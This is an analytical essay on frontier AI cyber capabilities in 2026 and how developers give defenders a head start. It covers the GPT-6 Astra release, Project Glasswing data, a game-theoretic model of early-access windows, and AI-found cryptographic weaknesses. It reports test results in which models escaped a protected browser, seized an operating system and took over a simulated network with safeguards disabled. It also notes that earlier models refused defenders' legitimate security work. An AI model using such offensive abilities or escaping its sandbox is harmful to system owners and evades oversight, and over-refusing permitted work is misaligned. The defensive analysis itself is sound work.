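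General appeals reach the defenders Glasswing left out. A hospital administrator could use the Five Eyes statement to argue for a larger security budget. But operators often ignore even detailed emails about their own machines, and an appeal that leaves readers to work out what is vulnerable will probably do worse.

### GPT-6 Astra: a month's notice and a short head start

The August letter did not mention that OpenAI was a week away from releasing a model with stronger hacking abilities than any it had released before. OpenAI had announced this separately in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7. There the company reported that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" rating for an upcoming model called Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before.

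"Critical" is the top level for cyber risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "High".

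The August 7 notice came 27 days before Astra's release, but OpenAI gave no release date, so defenders couldn't have known how long they had. The notice described the new capability and OpenAI's own precautions, such as stricter isolation and constant monitoring, and promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test the model. It did not list defenses that would become less reliable.

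Three days later, OpenAI gave defenders more practical help by expanding Daybreak, its program for approved defenders, and introducing GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber was an existing model modified to refuse fewer security requests. Many defenders had found that models refused legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). They could now start searching for flaws with a weaker model than attackers might eventually use.

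On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. During testing, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. It also found two previously unknown flaws while working on a benchmark, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers. OpenAI would open advanced security work with Astra first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders through Daybreak. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers were the US government and companies with trusted access, which OpenAI did not name.

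OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited set of Daybreak organizations got it first, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This short wait annoyed some users. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologized and promised broader access soon.

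The US government reviewed Astra before its release, under a voluntary agreement whose terms are not public. When Fortune (2026) asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, how the review worked, he declined to explain. So defenders outside the government could not tell whether anyone had checked the model against the systems they rely on.

Anthropic gave no formal public notice before announcing Mythos Preview, but it kept the model from ordinary customers and gave some partners months of access. OpenAI gave the public almost four weeks' notice of Astra's abilities, but most Daybreak organizations got the model only days before paying customers did.

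OpenAI relied more on safeguards to keep attackers from using those abilities. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as software that screens requests and monitors accounts, were meant to catch what the model did not refuse. If the safeguards worked well, a short head start may have been enough for defenders to prepare for attacks using Astra itself, but they would still need time to prepare for similar models from other companies.

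GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, also with a Critical rating. There seems to be no public record that defenders were separately warned about it in advance. They had known since August that OpenAI's models were reaching this level, and approved organizations had been able to use GPT-6 Astra for about two months. Organizations that had acted on the earlier notice would have needed a new one less.

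On December 1 the UK institute AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test of both models on a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took it over without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to defeat a much smaller and weaker simulated network.

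The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with a good security team would be harder to break into. Many hospitals and small utilities have no such team, so the simulation may be more realistic for them than it looks.

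*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the design of the tests, urged organizations to reassess their resilience immediately. By then GPT-6 Astra had been out for almost three months.

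## How much a head start helps defenders, and how long it should last

Some of the first Project Glasswing partners had Claude Mythos Preview for about three months before ordinary customers could use a model of the same class. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records of software flaws to measure what a group of them did with the model. The November study is probably the most detailed evidence so far on whether early access helps defenders.

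### More flaws found

Most published flaws have an entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalog that records whose product has the flaw and when the flaw became public. Mosk collected all 176,384 entries published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws in Chinese products that appear only in China's national database.

The study counts 13 firms as having access: the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which announced in May that it had joined. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms have barred companies under Chinese control since September 2025, so none of them could get the model. Large Western firms would have resembled the partners more closely, but some of them may also have had access, because Anthropic gave it to about 150 unnamed organizations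 in June.

Mosk then estimated, for October 2025 to September 2026,

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access

where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month, and access is 1 for a partner from the month it joined and 0 otherwise. The firm effect allows for Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a router maker. The month effect allows for anything that changed for all firms at once. What remains is *β*, the extra growth at firms with the model. It came to 0.784, which means that access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. For the average partner, that was about 36 more flaws a month on top of the usual 29.

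The number of flaws that could do serious damage rose about two and a half times, and the increase included mistakes such as missing permission checks, which no automatic test can confirm. The increase doesn't seem to come from partners clearing out old reports, because the median time between reserving a catalog number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

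The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Five companies, most of them known for routers and other network equipment, account for about two thirds of the Chinese group's flaws, and their products have little in common with Windows or Chrome. Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China, ending the comparison in May, before any of those firms could have joined. In that comparison, disclosures rose by only about 40%. Much of the difference between the two estimates may be due to timing, since the effect measured against Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months.

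Partners' own security teams found only about a third of the extra flaws. Published finds by the average partner's team rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is the clearest sign that Mythos helped. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos, roughly tripled, and most of that growth came from people with no credited finds in 2024. They may have been using public AI models, which were also improving, and choosing famous products to search.

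Established outside researchers behaved differently. Many vendors pay outsiders for each valid report. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. These researchers were as likely as before to be active in a given month. The drop amounts to only about one fewer flaw every two years for those who had worked mostly on the partners' code, and part of it may continue an earlier trend. Still, the shift suggests that firms without the model gained a little from it, because some skilled researchers moved on to their products.

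### Whether attackers lost anything

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms. But the partners published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch, so the smaller share is not strong evidence that the head start prevented attacks.

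The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The firms then get a better model and publish another 1,200 flaws that no attacker knew about or wanted. Attackers still exploit 14, but the share is now 0.6%. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established" and attributes it to this kind of dilution.

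The number of zero-days stayed at about four a month across all the partners. It should have fallen if the model had let partners fix flaws that attackers were about to use. A fall may take longer to appear, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. With so few cases, even a large improvement would be hard to detect in six months.

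The unchanged count is also mildly good news, because the partners had published far more flaws and every published flaw gives attackers information. A widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to attract attacks as the old ones, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. Yet Mosk found no sign that attackers took advantage, perhaps because they lack the capacity to use everything available to them. The data rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but not a moderate rise.

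### The repair backlog

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Mosk could not observe whether users installed fixes. The study found no slowdown in fixing. The partners handled flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative as quickly as before, and Linux distributors typically passed on fixes within a day. But these records include a flaw only after someone has fixed or published it, so they omit unpublished flaws still waiting for a fix.

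That queue may be long. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Mosk's estimate implies about 470 extra publications a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing the first 10,000 would take almost two years. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of organizations, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

More is known about the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software, because the company publishes a ledger of them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months into the project, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws listed as fixed and 4,866 more listed as reported to maintainers. Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, had made a similar count in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

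| Status in Anthropic's ledger | Early September 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In two months Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents this as a failure of the project.

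Comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings makes maintainers look slower than they are, since most of the findings have never reached a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that people had checked only about 6,000 of the 29,000 candidates the company had by October, and that this checking was the bottleneck. A fairer measure uses only the flaws that maintainers had received and that were either fixed or still open. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of those, slightly below the 5% to 26% that Lbath and colleagues found for flaws reported in bulk.

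Even that figure may be incomplete. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that the ledger omits flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic also did not update the ledger between late May and early September, so some fixes may be missing.

The new service offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up. According to VulnCheck, it moves some of the checking from Anthropic to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Reading 34 reports to find 15 vulnerabilities leaves maintainers less time to fix them.

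Mosk's results and the ledger are compatible. The partners are mostly rich companies repairing their own products, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Early access helps everyone who gets it find flaws faster, but it helps with the rest of the work, such as fixing them, only where there are people to do it. The backlog of unfixed flaws also becomes more dangerous once the head start ends, because anyone with a similar model can then find them.

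### A game with three players

Mosk's study covers one release in which Anthropic had already decided who would get the model. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use game theory to study which release policy a developer should choose. In their game, the developer moves first by announcing a window, measured in week-long rounds, during which only defenders have its new model and attackers are limited to the previous one. A window of zero means everyone gets the new model at once. The developer can also withhold it from both sides for all 48 rounds of the game.

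A defender and an attacker then compete over a small number of flaws, each taking one action per round. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Shipping always works, but the other steps can fail and need repeating. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every later round. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also try to derive an exploit from it. Attacks do less damage as more users install the patch, which takes nine weeks to reach everyone. Landolt and colleagues took that figure from the software industry's average repair time of 63 days.

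The chance that a step succeeds in any one week depends on which AI model the player has:

| Model | Find flaw | Build exploit | Derive exploit from patch | Write patch | Test patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 12% | 7% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17% | 12% | 15% | 22% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 17% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 29% | 31% | 37% |

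The last upgrade, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, helps attackers most because it nearly doubles the chance of building an exploit while raising the chance of writing a patch by less than a third.

For a window of *W* weeks, the developer's payoff is

*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*

where *u* is the defender's welfare, a negative number that combines the damage from attacks with the cost of the defender's own work, and *c* is what each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues set *c* at 0.05, on a scale where one week of attacks on completely unpatched users does damage of 1.

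When both sides always have the newest model, progress barely helps the defender. Moving both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the defender's welfare only from −13.79 to −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the defender has two flaws to fix, the best period of early access to Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the attack frequency to 0.27. The developer's payoff is 2.28 higher than under immediate release, even after subtracting 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 for the delay.

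The success rates are uncertain, so Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of the four upgrades in the table and solved the game for each set. Early access for defenders was the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, depending on the upgrade, and the share was highest for the upgrade to Mythos Preview.

### A worked example

The main result follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a step succeeds with chance *k* in each round, and let *m* be the average number of rounds it takes. The player always uses at least one round, and with chance 1 − *k* the step fails and the player starts it again. So *m* = 1 + (1 − *k*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*k*. A step with a one-in-five chance of success per round takes five rounds on average.

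If every step has the same chance *k* of succeeding in each round, the defender needs 3/*k* + 1 rounds on average and the attacker needs 2/*k*. The defender's total covers three uncertain steps and one round to ship.

| Chance per round, defender | Chance per round, attacker | Defender's average | Attacker's average | Defender ships before attacker is ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 16 rounds | 10 rounds | 23% of races |
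| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 rounds | 4 rounds | 11% of races |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 59% of races |

If both sides get a better model, both become faster and the attacker stays ahead. The defender's average deficit shrinks from six rounds to three, but its chance of winning the race falls by half, because no model shortens the round the defender spends shipping. If only the defender gets the better model, the defender moves ahead.

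The rates that Landolt and colleagues used for Mythos Preview follow the same pattern with smaller margins. If both sides have Opus 4.6, the defender takes 13.2 weeks on average and the attacker 11.7. If both have Mythos Preview, the defender takes 10.2 weeks and the attacker 7.1, so the attacker's lead roughly doubles, to about three weeks. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker still has Opus 4.6, the defender finishes in 10.2 weeks, a week and a half before the attacker.

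Chance makes individual races differ a lot from the average. Even in the last row of the table, the attacker is ready before the patch ships in a third of races, and the attacker and defender finish in the same round in another 7%.

A patch also protects only the users who have installed it. Suppose the defender ships in round 7 and the attacker is ready in round 10. If about 11% of users install the patch each week, as in the full model, only a third have it by round 10, and the attacker can still hit the rest.

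The example also assumes that the attacker never gets the better model. If the head start ends after four rounds and the attacker's chance then rises to 0.5, the attacker's average drops from 10 rounds to 6.3. That is less than the defender's 7, so four rounds is too short to put the defender ahead. Six rounds would be just enough, because the attacker's average would then be 7.2.

### How far to trust the 24 weeks

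The success rates in the game are estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, not measurements. Landolt and colleagues gave the model a set of benchmark results and developers' system cards, told it to play five kinds of security expert, and asked for estimates in each role. They used the disagreement among the five as the measure of uncertainty. Five roles played by one model probably share most of its mistakes, and the random draws cannot reveal an error shared by all five. The range of 80% to 95% shows that the result holds despite their disagreement, but it is not the probability that early access is the right policy.

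A rough comparison with Mosk's data suggests that the game is too optimistic about how fast vendors work. With Opus 4.6, the game's defender takes about 60 days on average from finding a flaw to shipping a patch. Before the Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, they typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and they fixed only 28% of such flaws within 90 days.

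Landolt and colleagues also assumed a cost of delay, choosing a value from the range in which the best early-access window falls between immediate release and no release. Early access remained the best choice for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined, but its ideal length depended heavily on that cost.

The payoff also includes all of the defender's losses, but a real developer bears only some of them, as vendors do in the older model of disclosure deadlines. The defender gains 3.48 from the 24-week window, and the developer loses 1.2. A developer that bore less than about a third of the defender's losses would therefore rather release the model at once than wait 24 weeks, although it might still accept a shorter window.

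The best length for the window is even more sensitive to the number of flaws. It is 12 weeks for one flaw and 24 for two. The calculation becomes too large to run for more than three flaws, and Mythos Preview found thousands. Real vendors work on many flaws at once, so the window would not keep doubling. But the game gives no good reason to prefer 24 weeks to 12 or 40.

Finally, the attacker in the game cannot steal the new model or get an equivalent one elsewhere. But outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and other companies were building similar models. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between developers to future work.

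The game supports giving defenders first access to a dangerous new model more strongly than it supports a particular length of head start. The case for first access depends mainly on the defender having more to do than the attacker, which is usually true of software. A developer that accepts this case still has to look outside the game to decide how long the head start should last.

### What ends a head start

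A head start ends when the developer releases the model. It can end earlier than the developer planned if someone steals the model or another developer catches up. Toner's "adaptation buffer" runs out once other developers have spread the capability widely, so a single developer can't protect anyone for longer than that by being cautious.

Open-weight models are the best marker for the end of the buffer, since their makers cannot monitor users or take the models back. Recent estimates of their lag range from about three to seven months. The research group Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, which Mosk cites, found that two leading Chinese models performed about as well on cyber tasks as US models released four to seven months earlier. Sebastian Raschka's *How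 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) estimated the lag in general ability at about three months by comparing the best open-weight model with the best publicly available closed models.

The cyber estimates are more relevant to hacking, but the three-month figure is still a reason for caution. Mythos Preview's hacking skill was a by-product of general progress, so an open-weight model that catches up in general capability could catch up in hacking soon after.

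An average lag is also a poor guide to the lag for a particular skill, since Lbath and colleagues found lags ranging from about four months to ten. A developer cannot know in advance how soon others will match its next model, but it can lengthen the buffer by giving defenders the model before its public release. Raschka measured the lag behind public models, so this early access adds to those three months.

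The buffer has to be long enough for repairs. Reliable figures for how quickly banks and utilities patch are harder to find than figures for software vendors, but industry rules give some idea. The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, requires firms to install patches for critical flaws within a month of release. The North American standard for power grid security, CIP-007, gives operators 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing without it. These periods start only once a patch exists, so the buffer also has to cover the time the vendor needs to produce one.

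| Work to be done | Rough total time | Within three months? | Within six to seven months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixes a reported flaw | 110 days | No | Yes |
| Vendor fixes it, bank patches its card systems within the limit | 140 days | No | Yes |
| Vendor fixes it, typical software user installs the patch | 170 days | No | Barely |
| Vendor fixes it, grid operator uses the full 70 days | 180 days | No | Barely, if it patches at all |
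| Everyone replaces a method such as SHA-1 | Many years | No | No |

These totals are approximate because they add up typical times and legal or contractual limits. The real times may be shorter, since vendors can fix an urgent flaw in days and AI tools may speed up the other steps. But the totals may also be too low, because the table assumes that the right vendor already knows about the flaw, and most of Anthropic's findings were still waiting for someone to check them.

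The 24-week window from the game has the same problem. It is a few weeks shorter than the six to seven months that Epoch AI estimated, but almost twice as long as Raschka's three months. If a developer planned to wait 24 weeks, an open-weight model could end the head start halfway through.

For ordinary software flaws, a head start of about six months would give defenders time to do most of the work, while three months would be enough only for the faster part. But a fixed number of weeks is a poor way to set the head start. A developer could instead track how many of its reported flaws vendors had fixed and how many users had installed the fixes. It could then widen access once most users had installed them, or once a comparable model was about to appear elsewhere. Anthropic's ledger already contains some of the numbers needed for this.

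No realistic head start is long enough to replace an entire defense. Early access to a frontier model would not help much with that either, because a bank needs only an early warning to switch off its voice check.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November 30, 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, though he still considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable (Amodei, 2026). He announced that, as a first step, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Because pretraining is the first stage of building a model, this delay came long before there was anything to release.

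*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives the delay's stated purpose as improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Alignment means getting the model to act as its developers intend. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

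Anthropic's decision to pause releases was separate from the six weeks, though some reports, including *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), described the six weeks as a release delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported this pause, which had no announced end date.

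In both cases, Anthropic wanted time for its own work rather than for repairs at banks or utilities. Defenders may still benefit, because the defenses that the next model will make obsolete will probably last a little longer, unless a competitor releases a comparable model first. According to ABC News, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Anthropic expects to make up part of the delay through smaller research projects that it has not paused.

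Six weeks is less than half the 110 days that the Glasswing partners typically took to fix a reported flaw. It also comes without a new tool or any information about which defenses are at risk, so a bank would not know what to do with the time. The work on security could matter more, since a thief who copies a model's weights ends the head start immediately.

The release pause is closer to what defenders need, because the models already exist and someone could test defenses with them. Anthropic has also promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on AI capabilities during its first 14 days, and Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days. Anthropic could spend those two weeks testing the model against common safeguards, such as identity checks and standard network protections, and tell the organizations that rely on any safeguards that failed.

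## Weaknesses in internet cryptography: the warnings of 2026

The encryption that protects the internet takes longer to replace than almost any other defense. In 2026, AI models began finding weaknesses in it, and their developers published less about the findings that could do more harm. In July, Anthropic published attacks on a method that nobody used yet and on a shortened version of a common one. In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in an outdated form of RSA. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but they would not identify the affected methods.

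### What public-key cryptography protects, and why replacing it takes years

A shopper and an online store share no secret key when they first connect, so they rely on public-key cryptography. The store keeps one key private and publishes a matching one. The shopper's browser uses the public key to check that it has reached the real store, and the two sides then agree on a secret key for the rest of the visit. Phones use similar keys to check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, lists web traffic, online banking and card payments among the things that the public-key methods RSA and elliptic curves protect. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, adds cars and electrical grids.

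The method is safe only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one. With RSA, the owner picks two large prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *N* = *pq*. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from *N* is extremely slow, and anyone who did so could compute the private key. With elliptic curves, the owner picks a secret number *d* and publishes the point *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed, public starting point on the curve. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, but recovering *d* from *Q* is slow. On the common 256-bit curves, the best publicly known attack takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

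Replacement is slow because both ends of a connection must support the new method before either can drop the old one, and many organizations don't know everywhere they use cryptography. The new methods also need more space, and small devices may not have the memory. A signature made with a 256-bit curve takes up 64 bytes, while one made with the smallest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, takes up 2,420. Replacement is hardest for chips that check a signature on their own software each time they start, because owners may be unable to change the method such a chip uses and would then have to replace the hardware.

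*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that an executive order from June 2026 gives US government agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography. Their most important systems must switch to it for exchanging keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031.

Encryption has an earlier deadline than signatures, because a spy can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once an attack exists. A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows when this becomes a problem. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years. Some data will be exposed if

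*x* + *y* > *z*

For example, suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for five years, replacing its encryption takes four years, and attackers need eight years to break the current encryption. Records that the hospital sends in the first three years are safe, but attackers will be able to read those sent in the fourth year before their five years are up. When an AI model finds a faster attack, the time attackers need (*z*) may become much shorter, and only the model's developer knows this.

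### The published attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 28, 2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed. The first is on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency.

HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its public key is a scrambled description of a simple lattice, and finding the private key means undoing the scrambling. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry, a way of moving the grid exactly onto itself, would make an attack possible. They had not shown whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice, but the model found one. The whole attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For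 the smallest version of HAWK, it cut the expected work of recovering a private key from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

Attacks on larger HAWK keys remain impractical. But restoring the intended security would require doubling the key size, which would remove many of the reasons for choosing HAWK over its rivals.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. When it announced the attack publicly, it also posted it to NIST's public mailing list, with full technical details and demonstration code. This gave the designers four to eight weeks' notice. HAWK had no users to protect, so the designers could spend that time checking the attack and considering whether the scheme was worth repairing. Anthropic did not report how they responded.

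The second attack is on AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has, and this attack works on seven. In the best earlier method, the attacker had to look up 256 possible values of an unknown quantity in an enormous table of stored results. The model devised a fingerprint that is the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker can skip that guess, and the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster. It is still impractical, because the attacker would have to get the target to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages.

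Publishing these attacks in full did little harm. It also followed the field's normal practice, because cryptographers trust a method only after many people have tried to break it. The work revealed two difficulties that a developer would face in warning people about a more dangerous finding.

Confirming a finding takes time. The model found the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish. A developer that waits until it is certain before warning people shortens the defenders' head start, though an immediate warning may be a false alarm.

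A model's failure to find an attack is also weak evidence of safety. In early runs, the model kept reporting that nobody could improve on existing attacks against AES. It made progress only after a researcher prompted it several times to look for original ideas. A developer that stopped after the early runs might have concluded that its model posed no threat to ciphers.

In its July post, Anthropic called these attacks the strongest it had found. It also asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems, and suggested that academia, government and industry work out the answer together, though they had only a few months to do so.

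### Google DeepMind and 1024-bit RSA

Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026) describes weaknesses that AI agents, guided by human experts, found within weeks. One lets an attacker bypass older protections on digital signatures. The other concerns factoring many 1024-bit keys together.

The number 1024 is the length of *N* in binary digits, and longer keys are harder to factor. NIST had told federal agencies to stop making signatures with 1024-bit keys by the end of 2013, so anyone still using them had well over a decade of general notice. There seems to be no public record of a separate warning about these two weaknesses before Google's announcement. The remaining users are probably running old equipment that is hard to change, like the payment terminals that delayed the end of SHA-1.

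Google could safely say exactly what was affected because a remedy already existed. Owners of old systems could search for 1024-bit keys and replace them with longer ones. The December notices did not tell operators which methods the new discoveries affected.

### The rumors of late November

Many people confused Anthropic's papers about lattices, which it published in full, with the withheld work by Anthropic and OpenAI. The two were separate pieces of research that became public in the same week.

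Anthropic sent drafts of the lattice papers to the US government and independent cryptographers on November 16. According to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation said that Anthropic postponed publication twice while speculation grew online. Basis Desk is a cryptocurrency news site that writes its articles with AI, so the claim deserves some caution.

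**Saturday, November 28.** The Guardian reported that frontier AI labs were holding back major cryptography findings that could upend the security of the internet.

On Sunday, November 29, CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks* reported the formation of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Its 21 members, who include Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, all take part in a personal capacity. They planned to assess new attacks and advise on how to disclose them and notify the people affected. Nobody had established a link between the group and the Guardian's story, though readers could easily assume one from the timing. On its website, the group mentioned neither AI nor any particular method, and promised a first statement without giving a subject or date.

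On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published the lattice papers and the review group released its statement. The papers describe a way for a future quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US government's main post-quantum standards (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*).

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found no practical danger. The new attack becomes faster than older attacks only when *n*, one of the numbers that define the scheme, grows large. The standards fix *n* at 256 and increase a different number to add security. Against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack would need more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, far more than older attacks that are already impractical. CIRG still expected someone to improve the attack soon and advised users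 to choose the highest security level they could support.

The disclosure was well run. Independent experts had two weeks to examine the work, and their assessment appeared with the papers. But the public was expecting news that internet security had been broken, and the alarming findings concerned the standards that everyone was supposed to adopt. A manager who read only the headlines might have postponed the move to post-quantum cryptography. The review group warned against this because waiting would keep people on older systems that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

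### The notices of December 2

On Wednesday, December 2, the US government confirmed that the rumors had some basis. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own, told operators of systems that hold classified information to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, and that these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat".

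The same day, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote in a calmer joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

Both statements can be true because cryptographers call a method broken once someone finds an attack clearly faster than the designers meant to allow, even if nobody could carry it out in practice. The table shows how long various attacks would take an imaginary attacker who can perform a billion billion steps a second.

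| Steps needed to recover one key | Time required |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> | 11 trillion years |
| 2<sup>100</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 2<sup>90</sup> | 39 years |
| 2<sup>80</sup> | Two weeks |

A discovery that cut the work of an attack from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>100</sup> would excite cryptographers, but thieves could not use it. It would also make a further improvement more likely, which is a good reason to start a replacement that takes years. If the work fell to 2<sup>80</sup> steps, a rich government could recover a few valuable keys, but ordinary websites would stay safe. The agencies ruled out a threat that was both immediate and widespread, but not one that was immediate and narrow. They did not say how much the discoveries reduce the work.

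The NSA gave more detail in its advice than in its description of the threat. It told operators to list everywhere they use public-key methods, assess the risk and replace the most important systems first. It singled out signatures on built-in software, since later updates may be impossible, and told buyers to insist on post-quantum methods in new equipment. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a January 1 deadline in the agency's existing migration plan was a month away, so some recipients were already working on this.

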